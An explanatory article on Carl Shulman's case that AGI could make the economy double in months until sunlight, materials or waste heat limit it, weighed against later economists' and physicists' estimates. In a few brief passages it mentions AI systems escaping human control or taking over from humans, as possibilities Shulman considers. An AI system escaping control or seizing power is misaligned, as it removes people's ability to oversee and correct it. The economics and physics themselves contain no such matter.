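# Carl Shulman's estimates of how fast and how far an AI-run economy could grow before it meets physical limits

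## Shulman's argument and the premises it rests on

The world economy now doubles about every 15 to 20 years. Carl Shulman has argued that the doubling time could fall to months once machines do all the work, and that the economy could keep doubling until it ran short of sunlight, materials or ways to shed heat. His claim assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work humans can do, including controlling robots, at a competitive cost. Researchers call growth explosive when economic output rises by 30% a year or more, which doubles an economy in about 2.6 years. In an industrial explosion, physical production grows at an accelerating rate once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human labour.

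Shulman is an independent researcher who studied philosophy and law and has thought about the effects of advanced AI for about 20 years. In 2023 he was also an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Shulman made the argument in two long interviews. The first, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* in June 2023, was mostly about how AI could speed up its own development and whether it might escape human control. In one part, he discussed how existing factories could build the first large robot workforce and how soon that workforce could double. A year later, Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. In it, he added estimates of how much energy an AI-run economy could use before reaching a limit, and he answered objections,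 many of them from economists.

A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second, and a human body uses about 100 watts. If 1,000 robots each draw 100 watts and their number doubles every year, there will be 2,000 after one year, 4,000 after two, and about a million after ten. Together, those million robots will draw about 100 million watts, the output of a small power station. This is exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The doubling time here is one year. If it were one month, there would be about a million robots after ten months.

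### Why labour would stop limiting growth

Suppose a country doubles its factories and keeps the same workforce. Each factory now has half the staff, so the new ones add much less output than the old ones did. Investors keep adding machines until the return on another one is too low to make saving worthwhile. After that, growth has to come from more workers or better technology. Human reproduction limits how fast the workforce can grow, and Shulman put that limit at about 4% a year.

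AGI would remove this limit, because an investor could then buy the labour along with the factory. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that cheap cognitive work would speed up innovation and that industry could expand without waiting for more people. Robots need not be plentiful at the start. In the 2023 interview he described workers with a phone and a headset doing physical tasks with skill supplied by AI systems, until there were enough robots to replace the workers.

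A standard production function shows the change. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review by two researchers at the research group Epoch, use this one:

$$Y = A\,L^{0.7}K^{0.3}$$

Here *Y* is output, *A* the level of technology, *L* labour and *K* capital, meaning machines and buildings. If *L* is fixed, doubling *K* raises output by only 23%, and ten times the capital merely doubles it. If *L* can double along with *K*, output doubles too, and the larger output pays for the next round. Erdil and Besiroglu write this by giving labour the kind of equation that economists normally keep for capital:

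$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{s f Y}{c} - \delta L$$

In the model, the economy saves a share *s* of its output and spends a fraction of those savings on AI workers, which cost *c* each. A proportion of the existing stock wears out each year. Growth settles at a steady rate that rises with *s* and falls with *c*. Without technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if *c* is below about $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), or roughly $15,000 for an economy that saves a fifth of its output.

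Their own estimate of *c*, based on 2023 chip prices and a mid-range guess at the computing power of a human brain, was also $15,000, so the condition only just held. If the brain's computing power were ten times higher, which they treat as possible, the economy would have to save everything it produced. They also left out the cost of robot bodies. In the condition's favour, they expected computing hardware to keep halving in price about every two and a half years. The claim that labour would no longer limit growth is therefore more secure than any particular growth rate derived from it.

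If AI also does research, *A* rises as well, and growth can accelerate instead of holding steady. Erdil and Besiroglu use an existing estimate of how much harder new ideas have become to find, and calculate that growth accelerates as long as doubling labour and capital together raises output by at least about 60%. Most economists would expect an increase closer to 100%.

In Shulman's account, the expansion continues until natural resources limit it. On Earth, that could mean no more room for solar panels, too little metal, or more waste heat than the planet can tolerate, and industry could then continue in space. When Wiblin asked how likely it was that such a transition would happen, or clearly begin, within 20 years (by 2044), Shulman answered that it was "more likely than not". He was less sure how fast AI would improve itself along the way. He thought it "quite likely" that a self-replicating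 industry would eventually grow to its resource limits, and said this could happen even if AI systems took over from humans, though a takeover was not his median expectation.

### What AI might leave undone

Economists most often object by citing the Baumol effect. When productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, its products become cheaper and their share of spending shrinks, while the parts that improve slowly take up a growing share. Farming once made up most of the economy but is now a small part, so doubling farm productivity again would add little to total output. If AI transformed most work but left some essential tasks to people, those tasks would eventually limit how fast the economy could grow.

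The world does billions of times more arithmetic than it did when clerks were paid to calculate, but that arithmetic does not bring in billions of times what the clerks earned, because the work around it did not grow as fast. Shulman estimated that each doubling of computing power had historically raised the computer industry's revenue by roughly a fifth of a doubling. He expects that fraction to rise to one or more as computers take on more kinds of work.

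His main reply is that many versions of the objection implicitly abandon the assumption of AGI. AGI by definition can do any job that humans can, including the management and marketing that some objectors say firms will still need. That leaves things that nobody can make more of, such as the original *Mona Lisa*. People who cared only about spending hours in front of it would gain nothing from AI, but Shulman considers such preferences absurd as a description of real people. He also pointed out that the Baumol effect operated throughout the Industrial Revolution, and the world still became hundreds of times richer.

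That precedent is good evidence about how rich an economy can become but weak evidence about how fast, because a hundredfold increase over 200 years is growth of just 2.3% a year.

Shulman also considered a case in which a sector that AI cannot improve grows from 1% to 99% of the economy while everything else becomes 1,000 or 10,000 times more abundant. He thought people's total consumption would still have risen a hundredfold or more. The type of formula that economists use for goods that substitute poorly for one another gives about 32-fold for 1,000 and 100-fold for 10,000, so his estimate was somewhat high in the first case, though the gain is enormous in both.

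Erdil and Besiroglu tested the objection more systematically. They let *f* stand for the share of tasks that only humans can do (a different *f* from the one above) and gave a second parameter, ρ, to how badly a glut in one task makes up for scarcity in another; the more negative ρ is, the worse the bottleneck. If AI supplies all the other tasks without limit and people move into those that remain, output rises by a factor of $f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$. They report these multiples:

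| Share of tasks left to humans | Mild bottleneck (ρ = −0.2) | Moderate (ρ = −0.4) | Severe (ρ = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million | 36,000 | 89 |
| 10% | 1 million | 3,200 | 32 |
| 25% | 4,100 | 128 | 8 |

The figures in the millions come from assuming unlimited AI labour and are not literal forecasts. The right-hand column is more informative. Output grows eightfold even if humans still do a quarter of tasks and the bottleneck is more severe than most estimates support. That counts as explosive growth if it happens within about eight years. But those estimates measure how well capital as a whole has replaced labour as a whole in the United States, and nobody knows whether they hold for an economy that is three-quarters automated.

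The review covers nine counterarguments, including regulation, slow automation, scarce land and energy, and a preference for human service. Erdil and Besiroglu judge five of them "unlikely" to block explosive growth and four "very unlikely". They still put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, given AGI, because several weak objections can add up to a substantial one and because no one has tested the models under such conditions. They conclude that high confidence is unwarranted in either direction, though they consider odds below 20% unreasonably low. Shulman commented on the review and Open Philanthropy supported it, so it is not wholly independent of him.

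Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), make the fullest sceptical case in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Studying American growth by task, they find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines, but the tasks not yet automated, which they call weak links, hold back total output. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, an early draft projected output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becoming detectable some time after 2100. The results depend heavily on the assumed pace of AI. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor, a blogger, expects at least 30% by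 then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

The two camps are closer in theory than these numbers suggest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that growth will accelerate only when the vast majority of weak links have been automated, and Erdil and Besiroglu's formula has the same property. With ρ at −1, automating a tenth of all tasks raises output by 23%, automating half raises it fourfold, and automating nine-tenths raises it a hundredfold, so nearly all of the gain comes near the end. In 2019, the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues stressed full automation as the condition for explosive growth because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes, fast progress on some tasks cannot keep total output growing fast while other essential tasks lag behind. A model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas*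 (2026), allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Shulman's conditional claim about what follows once AGI exists holds up fairly well against the sceptics' work, which casts much more doubt on his date.

One version of the Baumol effect could persist after AGI arrives. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI in 2025 that new products start out scarce and expensive, take a large share of spending when they become moderately cheap, and lose that share once they are abundant. If spending keeps shifting to the newest goods that are still hard to make, measured growth could stay modest for a while even as factories multiply. Trammell doubts this would keep growth near today's rate for long. He thinks growth is more likely than not to become ten times faster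 than it is now within 50 years.

He has also looked for signs that labour is already ceasing to matter. He used government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to trace how much of a product's price goes to owners of capital anywhere along its supply chain. The share would be 100% for a product that needed no human labour. For American semiconductors it was about half and had hardly changed, although those detailed figures come out only every five years.

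Forecasters do not expect a sharp break from past growth rates soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 people with an excellent forecasting record and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with a usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%.

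### Whether states would allow it

The argument also assumes that governments would allow all this construction. Wiblin observed that at these growth rates the world would at some point be building thousands of nuclear power stations every couple of months, when it now struggles to finish perhaps a dozen a year. Rich countries restrict the building of housing, factories and power plants. Shulman agreed that these restrictions are costly, and said that legal limits on building in New York and San Francisco push house prices to several times the cost of construction. He also agreed that safety rules had made nuclear power uncompetitive in most places, although it kills far fewer people than coal.

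He nevertheless thinks nuclear power is a poor guide, because a country that embraced it gained so little. France got cheap electricity but could not have supplied the rest of the world. A single permissive country with a self-expanding robot industry could grow until it mattered globally, expanding first at home and through its trading partners, and later at sea and in space. His example was the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai by making itself a favourable place to build. If the United States held back and the Emirates could multiply their income a hundredfold by allowing such an industry, he expects that they would allow it and that stricter countries would then reconsider.

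Shulman considers military rivalry the strongest of these pressures. An industry that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, so a rival only one year behind could be helpless. No country lost the Cold War for lack of civilian reactors, but the great powers all either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them for protection.

Erdil and Besiroglu take a similar view. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been only partly effective. They cite England's attempt from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers in the country. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament repealed them. The case shows how hard it is for one state to keep a technology that others want to itself, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if all the leading states wanted to go slowly.

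The permissive country would also depend on other countries for its first machines. Shulman noted that the Netherlands makes the lithography machines essential to the most advanced chips, and that Dutch participation is very important to American export controls. A few supplier states could probably delay a newcomer at least until it could make its own chips.

Shulman conceded most to the possibility that the great powers would agree to slow growth. He said that growth at full speed would fit as much change as the Industrial Revolution into a single election cycle. Even someone strongly in favour of growth might prefer the economy to double every year instead of every month, to leave time for dealing with new weapons or with AI systems that escape control. He had "reasonable hope" that the world would not go at the maximum speed, and thought a significant slowdown was possible if the powers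 could become less afraid of one another gaining a military advantage. Such an agreement would have to bind all of them, unlike a ban on nuclear power, which any single country can impose within its own borders.

Slowing from monthly to yearly doublings would lengthen a thousandfold expansion from ten months to ten years, but growth would still be 100% a year, more than three times the explosive threshold. To stay below that threshold, governments would have to keep the doubling time above 2.6 years for as long as the technology allowed faster growth. Shulman doubted that they would restrain growth so drastically, but he did not quantify that doubt.

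## How quickly an automated industry could copy itself

Shulman's estimate starts from the workers and factories that already exist. Manufacturers made only a few hundred thousand industrial robots in 2023, so AI would at first have to direct human workers. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that physical movement might be about 10% of the work people do. If office workers moved to manual jobs, a rich country could supply roughly ten times as much manual labor, and AI coaching would bring ordinary workers closer to the output of the best. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also expect a tenfold gain in physical output at this stage. They reach that figure by multiplying a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from extra manual workers.

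Those hands would then convert car factories to making robots. Shulman said the car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year and has revenue of over $2 trillion, and he estimated that the same mass of machinery would make about a billion human-sized robots a year. That is plausible by mass, since 60 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh 90 million tonnes, or 90 kilograms for each of a billion robots. But $2 trillion spread over a billion robots is $2,000 each, and Shulman's own example of a good industrial robot costs $50,000. He said that cars are worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, which understates the gap.

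*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, puts the current output of humanoid robots at perhaps 10,000 a year, and Davidson and Hadshar thought that fewer than 100,000 had ever existed. A billion a year would be 100,000 times current output, or about 17 doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total ever installed. If robots followed the same curve, a $100,000 robot would end up costing about $2,500, close to what the converted car industry could afford, but nobody has good data on whether they do.

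Shulman imagined this industry growing to ten times the size of today's car industry and making 10 billion robots a year. Human manual labor would then hardly matter, and growth would depend on how long robots, chips and factories take to reproduce themselves.

### Why a quick payback is not a quick doubling

Shulman approaches that question through payback time, the time a machine takes to earn its purchase price. An H100, a leading AI chip when he spoke, cost about $30,000 and in his view had roughly the computing power of a human brain. If it did work worth $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. A $50,000 robot that worked around the clock and outperformed a good factory worker might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, and so pay for itself in months.

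Later authors get similar results. Davidson and Hadshar calculate about five months, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate less than six months. Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculates six weeks in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). His figure is lower almost entirely because he prices the robot at $30,000, while the other two calculations use $100,000. All three value the robot's yearly output at roughly $225,000 to $265,000.

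These payback times are not doubling times. Shulman warned that financial and physical returns would diverge, partly because wages can fall. The chip earns back its price in 300 hours only while its work sells for $100 an hour. If millions of chips pushed that rate down to $1, payback would take 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years, even though the chip did the same work.

The other reason is that today's prices spread the cost of a factory over many years of production. An industry that doubles every year has to build a second set of factories within the year. If owners normally recover a factory's cost over ten years, recovering it in one raises the factory cost included in each product about tenfold.

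Suppose, for illustration, that the price of a $50,000 robot covers $25,000 of human labour, $15,000 of materials and energy, and $10,000 for the use of factories. If the industry doubled in a year, the factory charge would rise to $100,000. Automation removes the labour cost, so the robot would cost $115,000, which its output would easily cover if it produced $250,000 a year. The shortest possible doubling time is about eight months. At that pace the factory charge would be $150,000, and eight months of the robot's output would just cover the cost of another robot.

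Shulman expects savings of tenfold or more from mass production, better designs, closer supervision by AI and the end of payments for human expertise. He expects these savings to offset the higher capital cost. In the example, making factories and materials ten times cheaper shortens the eight months only to about two and a half, because faster growth raises the factory charge. This result is consistent with his conclusion that robots could double in months, but he assumes the savings, and the $250,000 still depends on today's wages.

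The estimate for chips has a wider margin for error. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and factories and equipment worth about $100 billion. If it had to recover that entire $100 billion from one year's customers, its prices would rise to about two and a half times their current level. Even if the $30,000 chip tripled in price, it would pay for itself in just over five weeks by earning $100 an hour. Building the same factories new would cost more than $100 billion, though, because accountants write down the value of old ones every year.

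### The energy needed to build more energy

Shulman makes the same argument in terms of energy, which avoids the trouble with wages. Energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. He told 80,000 Hours that the best solar cells already take less than a year, and that thin-film panels in equatorial deserts take about two-thirds of a year. He thought further progress could cut the doubling time for energy to about one month.

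If *P* is the power that the panels supply, *T* is their payback time and all their output goes into making more panels, then

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=\frac{P}{T}, \qquad \text{doubling time} = T\ln 2 \approx 0.69\,T$$

An energy payback time of eight months allows a doubling every five and a half months, and doubling every month needs a payback time of about 1.4 months. Shulman expects roughly another tenfold improvement, which would cut eight months to 0.8. That leaves a margin of a factor of less than two to cover the energy used to build solar factories and all the economy's other uses of power.

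Today's starting point is also less favourable than Shulman's best case. Binder says ordinary silicon panels in large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them. He calculates that in an economy that has replaced fossil fuels with electricity, a power sector built from solar panels would take about 1.6 years to reproduce itself. Machine-tool makers would take about a month, steelworks less than three weeks and AI computing about ten days. Energy is the tightest bottleneck in his model, and the power sector's time would have to fall about thirteenfold to permit monthly doubling.

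Shulman supports his expectation with the price of solar panels, which fell from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to around $1. But a panel's price only loosely tracks the energy needed to make it. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, so most of the energy savings would have to come from using less material.

Binder has sketched a system that does this. Its panels are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and last one year instead of 25. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After counting the factories and the delays in building them, he estimates that the system could double in about 16 days. Monthly doubling of energy therefore seems physically possible. But the design relies on perovskite tandem cells, layered thin-film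 cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder also had an AI model estimate the size of the factories, so 16 days is a rough bound rather than a forecast.

### What living things show

Organisms copy themselves much faster than any factory. Shulman's examples are cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight and can double in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed, a small floating plant that takes a couple of days. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. If that takes three weeks, they double about every three days, and each new fly has a brain, senses and legs.

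Wiblin objected that bigger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. A mouse population probably takes a couple of months to double, while a human population growing at 4% a year takes about 18 years. An economy that depends on many different materials and on parts as intricate as computer chips might therefore take years to double.

Shulman agreed that the trend is real but said much of it comes from the difficulty of finding food. Breeders have produced chickens that, with unlimited feed, grow larger than wild adults within six weeks. People also spend years learning, whereas a new computer can receive a complete copy of a trained AI system.

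His answer is more convincing about learning than about food. The chicken's six weeks don't include the time needed to create the farms and mills that supply its feed, and an automated industry would have to build its own equivalents. Binder points out that algae cannot carry electricity over long distances or hold up a large structure. Living things show that complex things can reproduce within days, but they are weak evidence of how quickly machines made of steel and silicon could.

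### Later estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimated the initial doubling time in two ways, assuming present-day machinery and plentiful AI labour. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they own. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to cut this by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. Their second method starts from the five months a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. Including the costs of building new factories, and of building them quickly, lengthens this to between one and two years, and savings on human expertise shorten it to about one year. They trust this method less. In one passage, however, they conclude that the initial doubling time would be "a few years".

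They expect growth to speed up from there. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the stock of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, and the first doubling of the stock took a year, the doubling time would fall to about a week after 17 doublings, and all 17 would take less than five years. They think a doubling time of days or weeks is a plausible limit because populations of fruit flies and rats can double in about six weeks.

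Humanoid robots have so many doublings ahead of them only because there are so few today. The argument is weaker for steelworks and power stations, which already exist on a vast scale and have fewer doublings left in which to become cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that whichever kind of equipment improves most slowly could hold back the rest.

Binder's method takes in the whole supply chain. He used the American input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, together with records of the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. If the economy reinvests everything, its output must satisfy

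$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *A* gives the materials and services they use up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the stock of equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. Binder looks for the mix of industries that gives the highest growth rate, *g*. Suppose an economy has a single industry, which uses half its output for materials and a tenth for replacements, and needs 50 cents' worth of equipment for each dollar of yearly output. The remaining 40 cents of each dollar can then expand the stock of equipment at a rate of 80% a year, which doubles it in about ten months.

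| Estimate | Method | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Robot payback, adjusted for capital costs and expected savings | Under a year, then months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Two years to build a factory, with three-quarters of factories making more factories | About 2.5 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Output per dollar of capital; robot payback | About a year, later perhaps days or weeks |
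| Binder | Input-output tables, everything reinvested | About a year |
| The same, with construction delays | | Well under two years |
| The same, without fossil fuels | | Nearer two years |

In Binder's result, growth would not slow significantly even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they are a small part of what the economy has to build. Consumption affects growth more, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

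These figures assume no new technology. Binder has also calculated how fast industry could double with existing technology if firms chose their methods for speed. They could stop building offices and other things that only human workers need, and use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Because robots would make labour cheap, they could also return to methods from as far back as 1947, which used more labour and less machinery. Together these changes would bring the doubling time to between four and eight months. He thinks better management would add little, because AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between average and leading plants. That makes the tripling that Davidson and Hadshar allow for better-run firms look high.

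Binder disagrees most with Shulman about how fast the economy would grow at first. Shulman thought that the output of robots could overtake that of all human physical labor in less than a year. In Binder's simulation of an economy that starts with today's mix of industries, total production takes several years to double, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but too few of the machine tools that make other machines. Electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production reaches tens of millions a year within a few years. Shulman assumes rapid technological progress during this period and Binder assumes none, so the actual pace could fall between their estimates, but a billion robots in the first year looks very unlikely.

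The agreement on "about a year" is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method they trust most, and both calculations use US government data on the same factories.

### Steps that take a fixed time

Some production steps take a fixed amount of time, no matter how many robots are available. Shulman considered crystals that need a certain number of days to grow and metal that has to cool, and said such a step would be a real constraint if it were essential to copying a factory. He had not found a good example. Binder's list of industrial delays includes a few, such as the roughly 90 days an advanced chip spends in production and the week or so it takes to refine copper.

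Such delays matter more as growth speeds up. If an industry would grow at a rate *k* when new equipment worked immediately, and equipment in fact starts work after a delay τ, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies $g e^{g\tau}=k$. This gives the following doubling times:

| Delay before new equipment works | Slower industry | Faster industry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 12 months | 2.4 months |
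| 9 months | 15 months | 4.3 months |

A delay that hardly affects Binder's one-year estimate would therefore be a serious obstacle to Shulman's monthly doublings.

Wiblin pointed out that chip factories take years to build. Shulman replied that chipmakers expand cautiously because they fear a fall in demand and struggle to train enough skilled staff, and that AGI would remove both problems. As evidence of this caution, he cited TSMC's 2023 forecast that AI chips would grow from 6% of its revenue to somewhere in the teens within five years. He expected a higher share.

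He was right that the forecast was too low. AI chips made up a "high teens" percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to a transcript on SemiWiki, so the company reached the top of its forecast range about three years early. In January 2026, TSMC said it expected AI-chip revenue to grow by more than 50% a year until 2029 and total revenue by about 25% a year. At those rates, AI chips would make up roughly a third of revenue by 2028. Zheng (2026), in *TSMC's Quarterly Net Profit Hits a Record High*, reports that high-performance computing, a broader category, made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and that demand still far exceeded supply.

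Chip factories are slow to build even when demand is strong. Zhang (2026), in *TSMC Earnings Call*, reports that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. An additional factory it announced in October 2026 should start volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. Materials go into a building gradually, so on average they sit unused for about half the construction time, or roughly nine months here. Binder doubts that chips would hold back the whole economy, because they are a small part of its capital, but he has not studied the question in detail. He estimates that robot crews working day and night might build ordinary factories in three to six months, though a chip factory also needs a long period of testing and adjustment before it can produce at full rate.

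## How much industry Earth could carry before it overheated

An industry that doubles every year soon reaches the planet's physical limits. Shulman measures this limit in energy, because every machine uses some and the Sun supplies a known amount. He told 80,000 Hours that people use on the order of 10¹³ watts, while about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Harvesting 5% to 10% of that sunlight would provide about a million watts for each person alive.

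His inputs are close to published figures. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives world energy use as 633 × 10¹⁸ joules a year, which is 2 × 10¹³ watts, or about 2,500 watts per person. Its figure for sunlight is equivalent to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Five per cent of Shulman's rounder figure for sunlight is 10¹⁶ watts, or 1.25 million watts for each of eight billion people, so his figure of a million watts per person is a cautious reading of his own range. Reaching 10¹⁶ watts would mean multiplying today's energy use by 500, which takes about nine doublings.

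Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits as an argument against explosive growth rarely work out how much growth those limits would allow. If output rose in step with energy use, a 500-fold increase in energy use would allow almost 24 years of growth at 30% a year.

### What a million watts could run

The human body uses 100 watts, 20 of which go to the brain. If machines were as efficient as living things, a million watts could run either 50,000 human brain equivalents, each matching the computation of one brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots. Some of the energy would also have to go to mines, furnaces and factories. The robots may need more power than a human body, too. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder assumes that a robot installing solar equipment draws about 1,000 watts, which would reduce the number of robots to 1,000.

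Shulman then estimated the value of this work. Millions of Americans earn over $100 an hour, and an AI system could work all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour, one brain equivalent would do $876,000 worth of work a year, and 50,000 of them would do about $44 billion worth. Shulman said "more than $50 billion", apparently because he had rounded $876,000 up to $1 million.

The rounding matters less than the choice of prices. For eight billion people, the total would be about three million times what the world economy now produces, and a glut on that scale would push wages far below $100 an hour. Shulman said that if energy became up to a thousand times more plentiful and skilled thinking millions of times more plentiful, a lawyer's time would become at least tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast. The $44 billion illustrates how much work the energy could support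 and is not a forecast of anyone's income.

The 20-watt figure is the most optimistic part of the budget. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, note that a modern AI chip draws more than 1,000 watts. If one such chip does the work of one brain, each person's million watts would run at most 1,000 brain equivalents, a fiftieth of Shulman's 50,000.

The laws of physics would easily allow a fiftyfold improvement. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, so at 20 watts it would use 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each operation, about seven million times Landauer's minimum. A chip erases many bits in each operation, but even if it erased a thousand, 20 watts would be thousands of times the minimum for the same number of operations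 a second. Engineers would still have to find the designs, and nobody knows how long that would take.

Much of Shulman's conclusion holds even without any improvement. Every person on Earth would have a thousand brain equivalents, which, working day and night, would put in as many hours as 4,400 full-time employees.

### A quarter of the planet under solar panels

At a sunny site, the ground receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Panels that turned 40% of this into electricity would deliver 80 watts per square metre, so generating 10¹⁶ watts would take 125 million square kilometres of panels. That area equals about a quarter of Earth's surface, or more than four-fifths of its land.

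Forty per cent is ambitious, though Shulman thinks 40% or 50% is achievable and mentions an extreme theoretical limit of about 77%. The thin plastic panels in Binder's design deliver only 40 watts per square metre after losses, so covering all the world's land with them would yield 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, well short of the target. Much of the industry would therefore have to float at sea. Shulman points out that most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and that most of the planet's surface belongs to no country. He imagines floating solar platforms, but adds that a rich society might prefer to leave the seas empty and put energy-intensive industries in space.

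Plants and algae store energy at a rate of about 10¹⁴ watts, five times what people use but less than a thousandth of the incoming sunlight. Shulman attributes the low share mostly to shortages of nutrients and water. Ocean life needs nutrients as well as light, but nutrients sink, so most of the open sea has little life except where currents bring them back up. Plants cannot cooperate to build pumps that would do the same elsewhere. Deserts have light but little water, and even on good farmland, pests, disease and unbalanced soil limit growth. Leaves also absorb only some wavelengths and use part of the energy they capture to stay alive, and many places have no leaves for much of the year.

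The small share of sunlight that living things capture is weak evidence about how much an industry could collect, because solar panels don't need water or nutrients to keep working.

### How much new heat Earth could shed

Nuclear power would take up far less space. Shulman said that fission plants could supply a great deal of energy, and that heat would then be the limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space. A warmer planet radiates more, so added heat raises the temperature until Earth loses heat as fast as it gains it.

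Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance as

$$\frac{S}{4}(1-A) + Q = \tau\sigma T^4$$

Here *S* is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, 1,360 watts per square metre. Dividing by four spreads it over the whole globe, night side included. *A* is the share that Earth reflects, about 0.3, so the planet absorbs an average of 238 watts per square metre. *Q* is the new heat, *T* the surface temperature, σ a physical constant, and τ a measure of how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere. Without new heat, the temperature is 288 kelvin, or 15°C. The warming is then

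$$\Delta T = 288\left[\left(1+\frac{Q}{238}\right)^{1/4}-1\right]$$

Today's energy use adds 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible next to the 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have released. But 10¹⁶ watts from fission or fusion would add about 20 watts per square metre, and the formula gives nearly 6°C of warming.

The formula assumes that the atmosphere and the planet's reflectivity stay the same, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, including these feedbacks. Twenty watts per square metre is about five times as much, which suggests about 15°C of warming. This is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates far beyond the conditions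 in which anyone has tested climate models. Balbi and Lingam agree that their formula probably underestimates the warming.

They also collect estimates of how much warming living things could stand. A rapid rise of about 6°C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12°C, large regions could become uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals, and at about 42°C the planet could begin to lose its water.

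Supplying Shulman's whole budget with nuclear power would therefore be disastrous. If people accepted only 1°C of extra warming, the same climate figures would allow about 1.3 watts of new heat per square metre, or roughly 80,000 watts per person. That is more than 30 times what each person uses now, but only about a twelfth of the million watts per person in Shulman's budget.

Zhu and Zhu suggest that AI could offset its own heat by cutting waste in the rest of the economy. This might help at first, but all human activity today releases only 2 × 10¹³ watts, so eliminating all that heat would free up just 0.2% of the budget. Reflecting sunlight could achieve more, and Balbi and Lingam mention particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space. To cancel 20 watts per square metre, these would have to turn away about 8% of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs, leaving less for crops and solar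 panels.

### Why solar power heats the planet less

Sunlight that strikes dark ground turns into heat on the spot. A solar panel in the same place converts some of that energy into electricity, which turns into heat later, wherever someone uses it, so the total heat is unchanged. Zhu and Zhu's conclusion that solar power is thermodynamically safe holds only if the panels are no darker than whatever they cover.

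Balbi and Lingam calculate the extra heat from solar panels that are darker than the surface they cover. If perfectly black panels replace a surface that reflects 30% of the light, as Earth does on average, the extra heat equals 30% of the power the panels absorb. Real panels turn only part of that power into electricity, which makes their advantage over nuclear power smaller. At 40% efficiency, the extra heat is 75% of the electricity.

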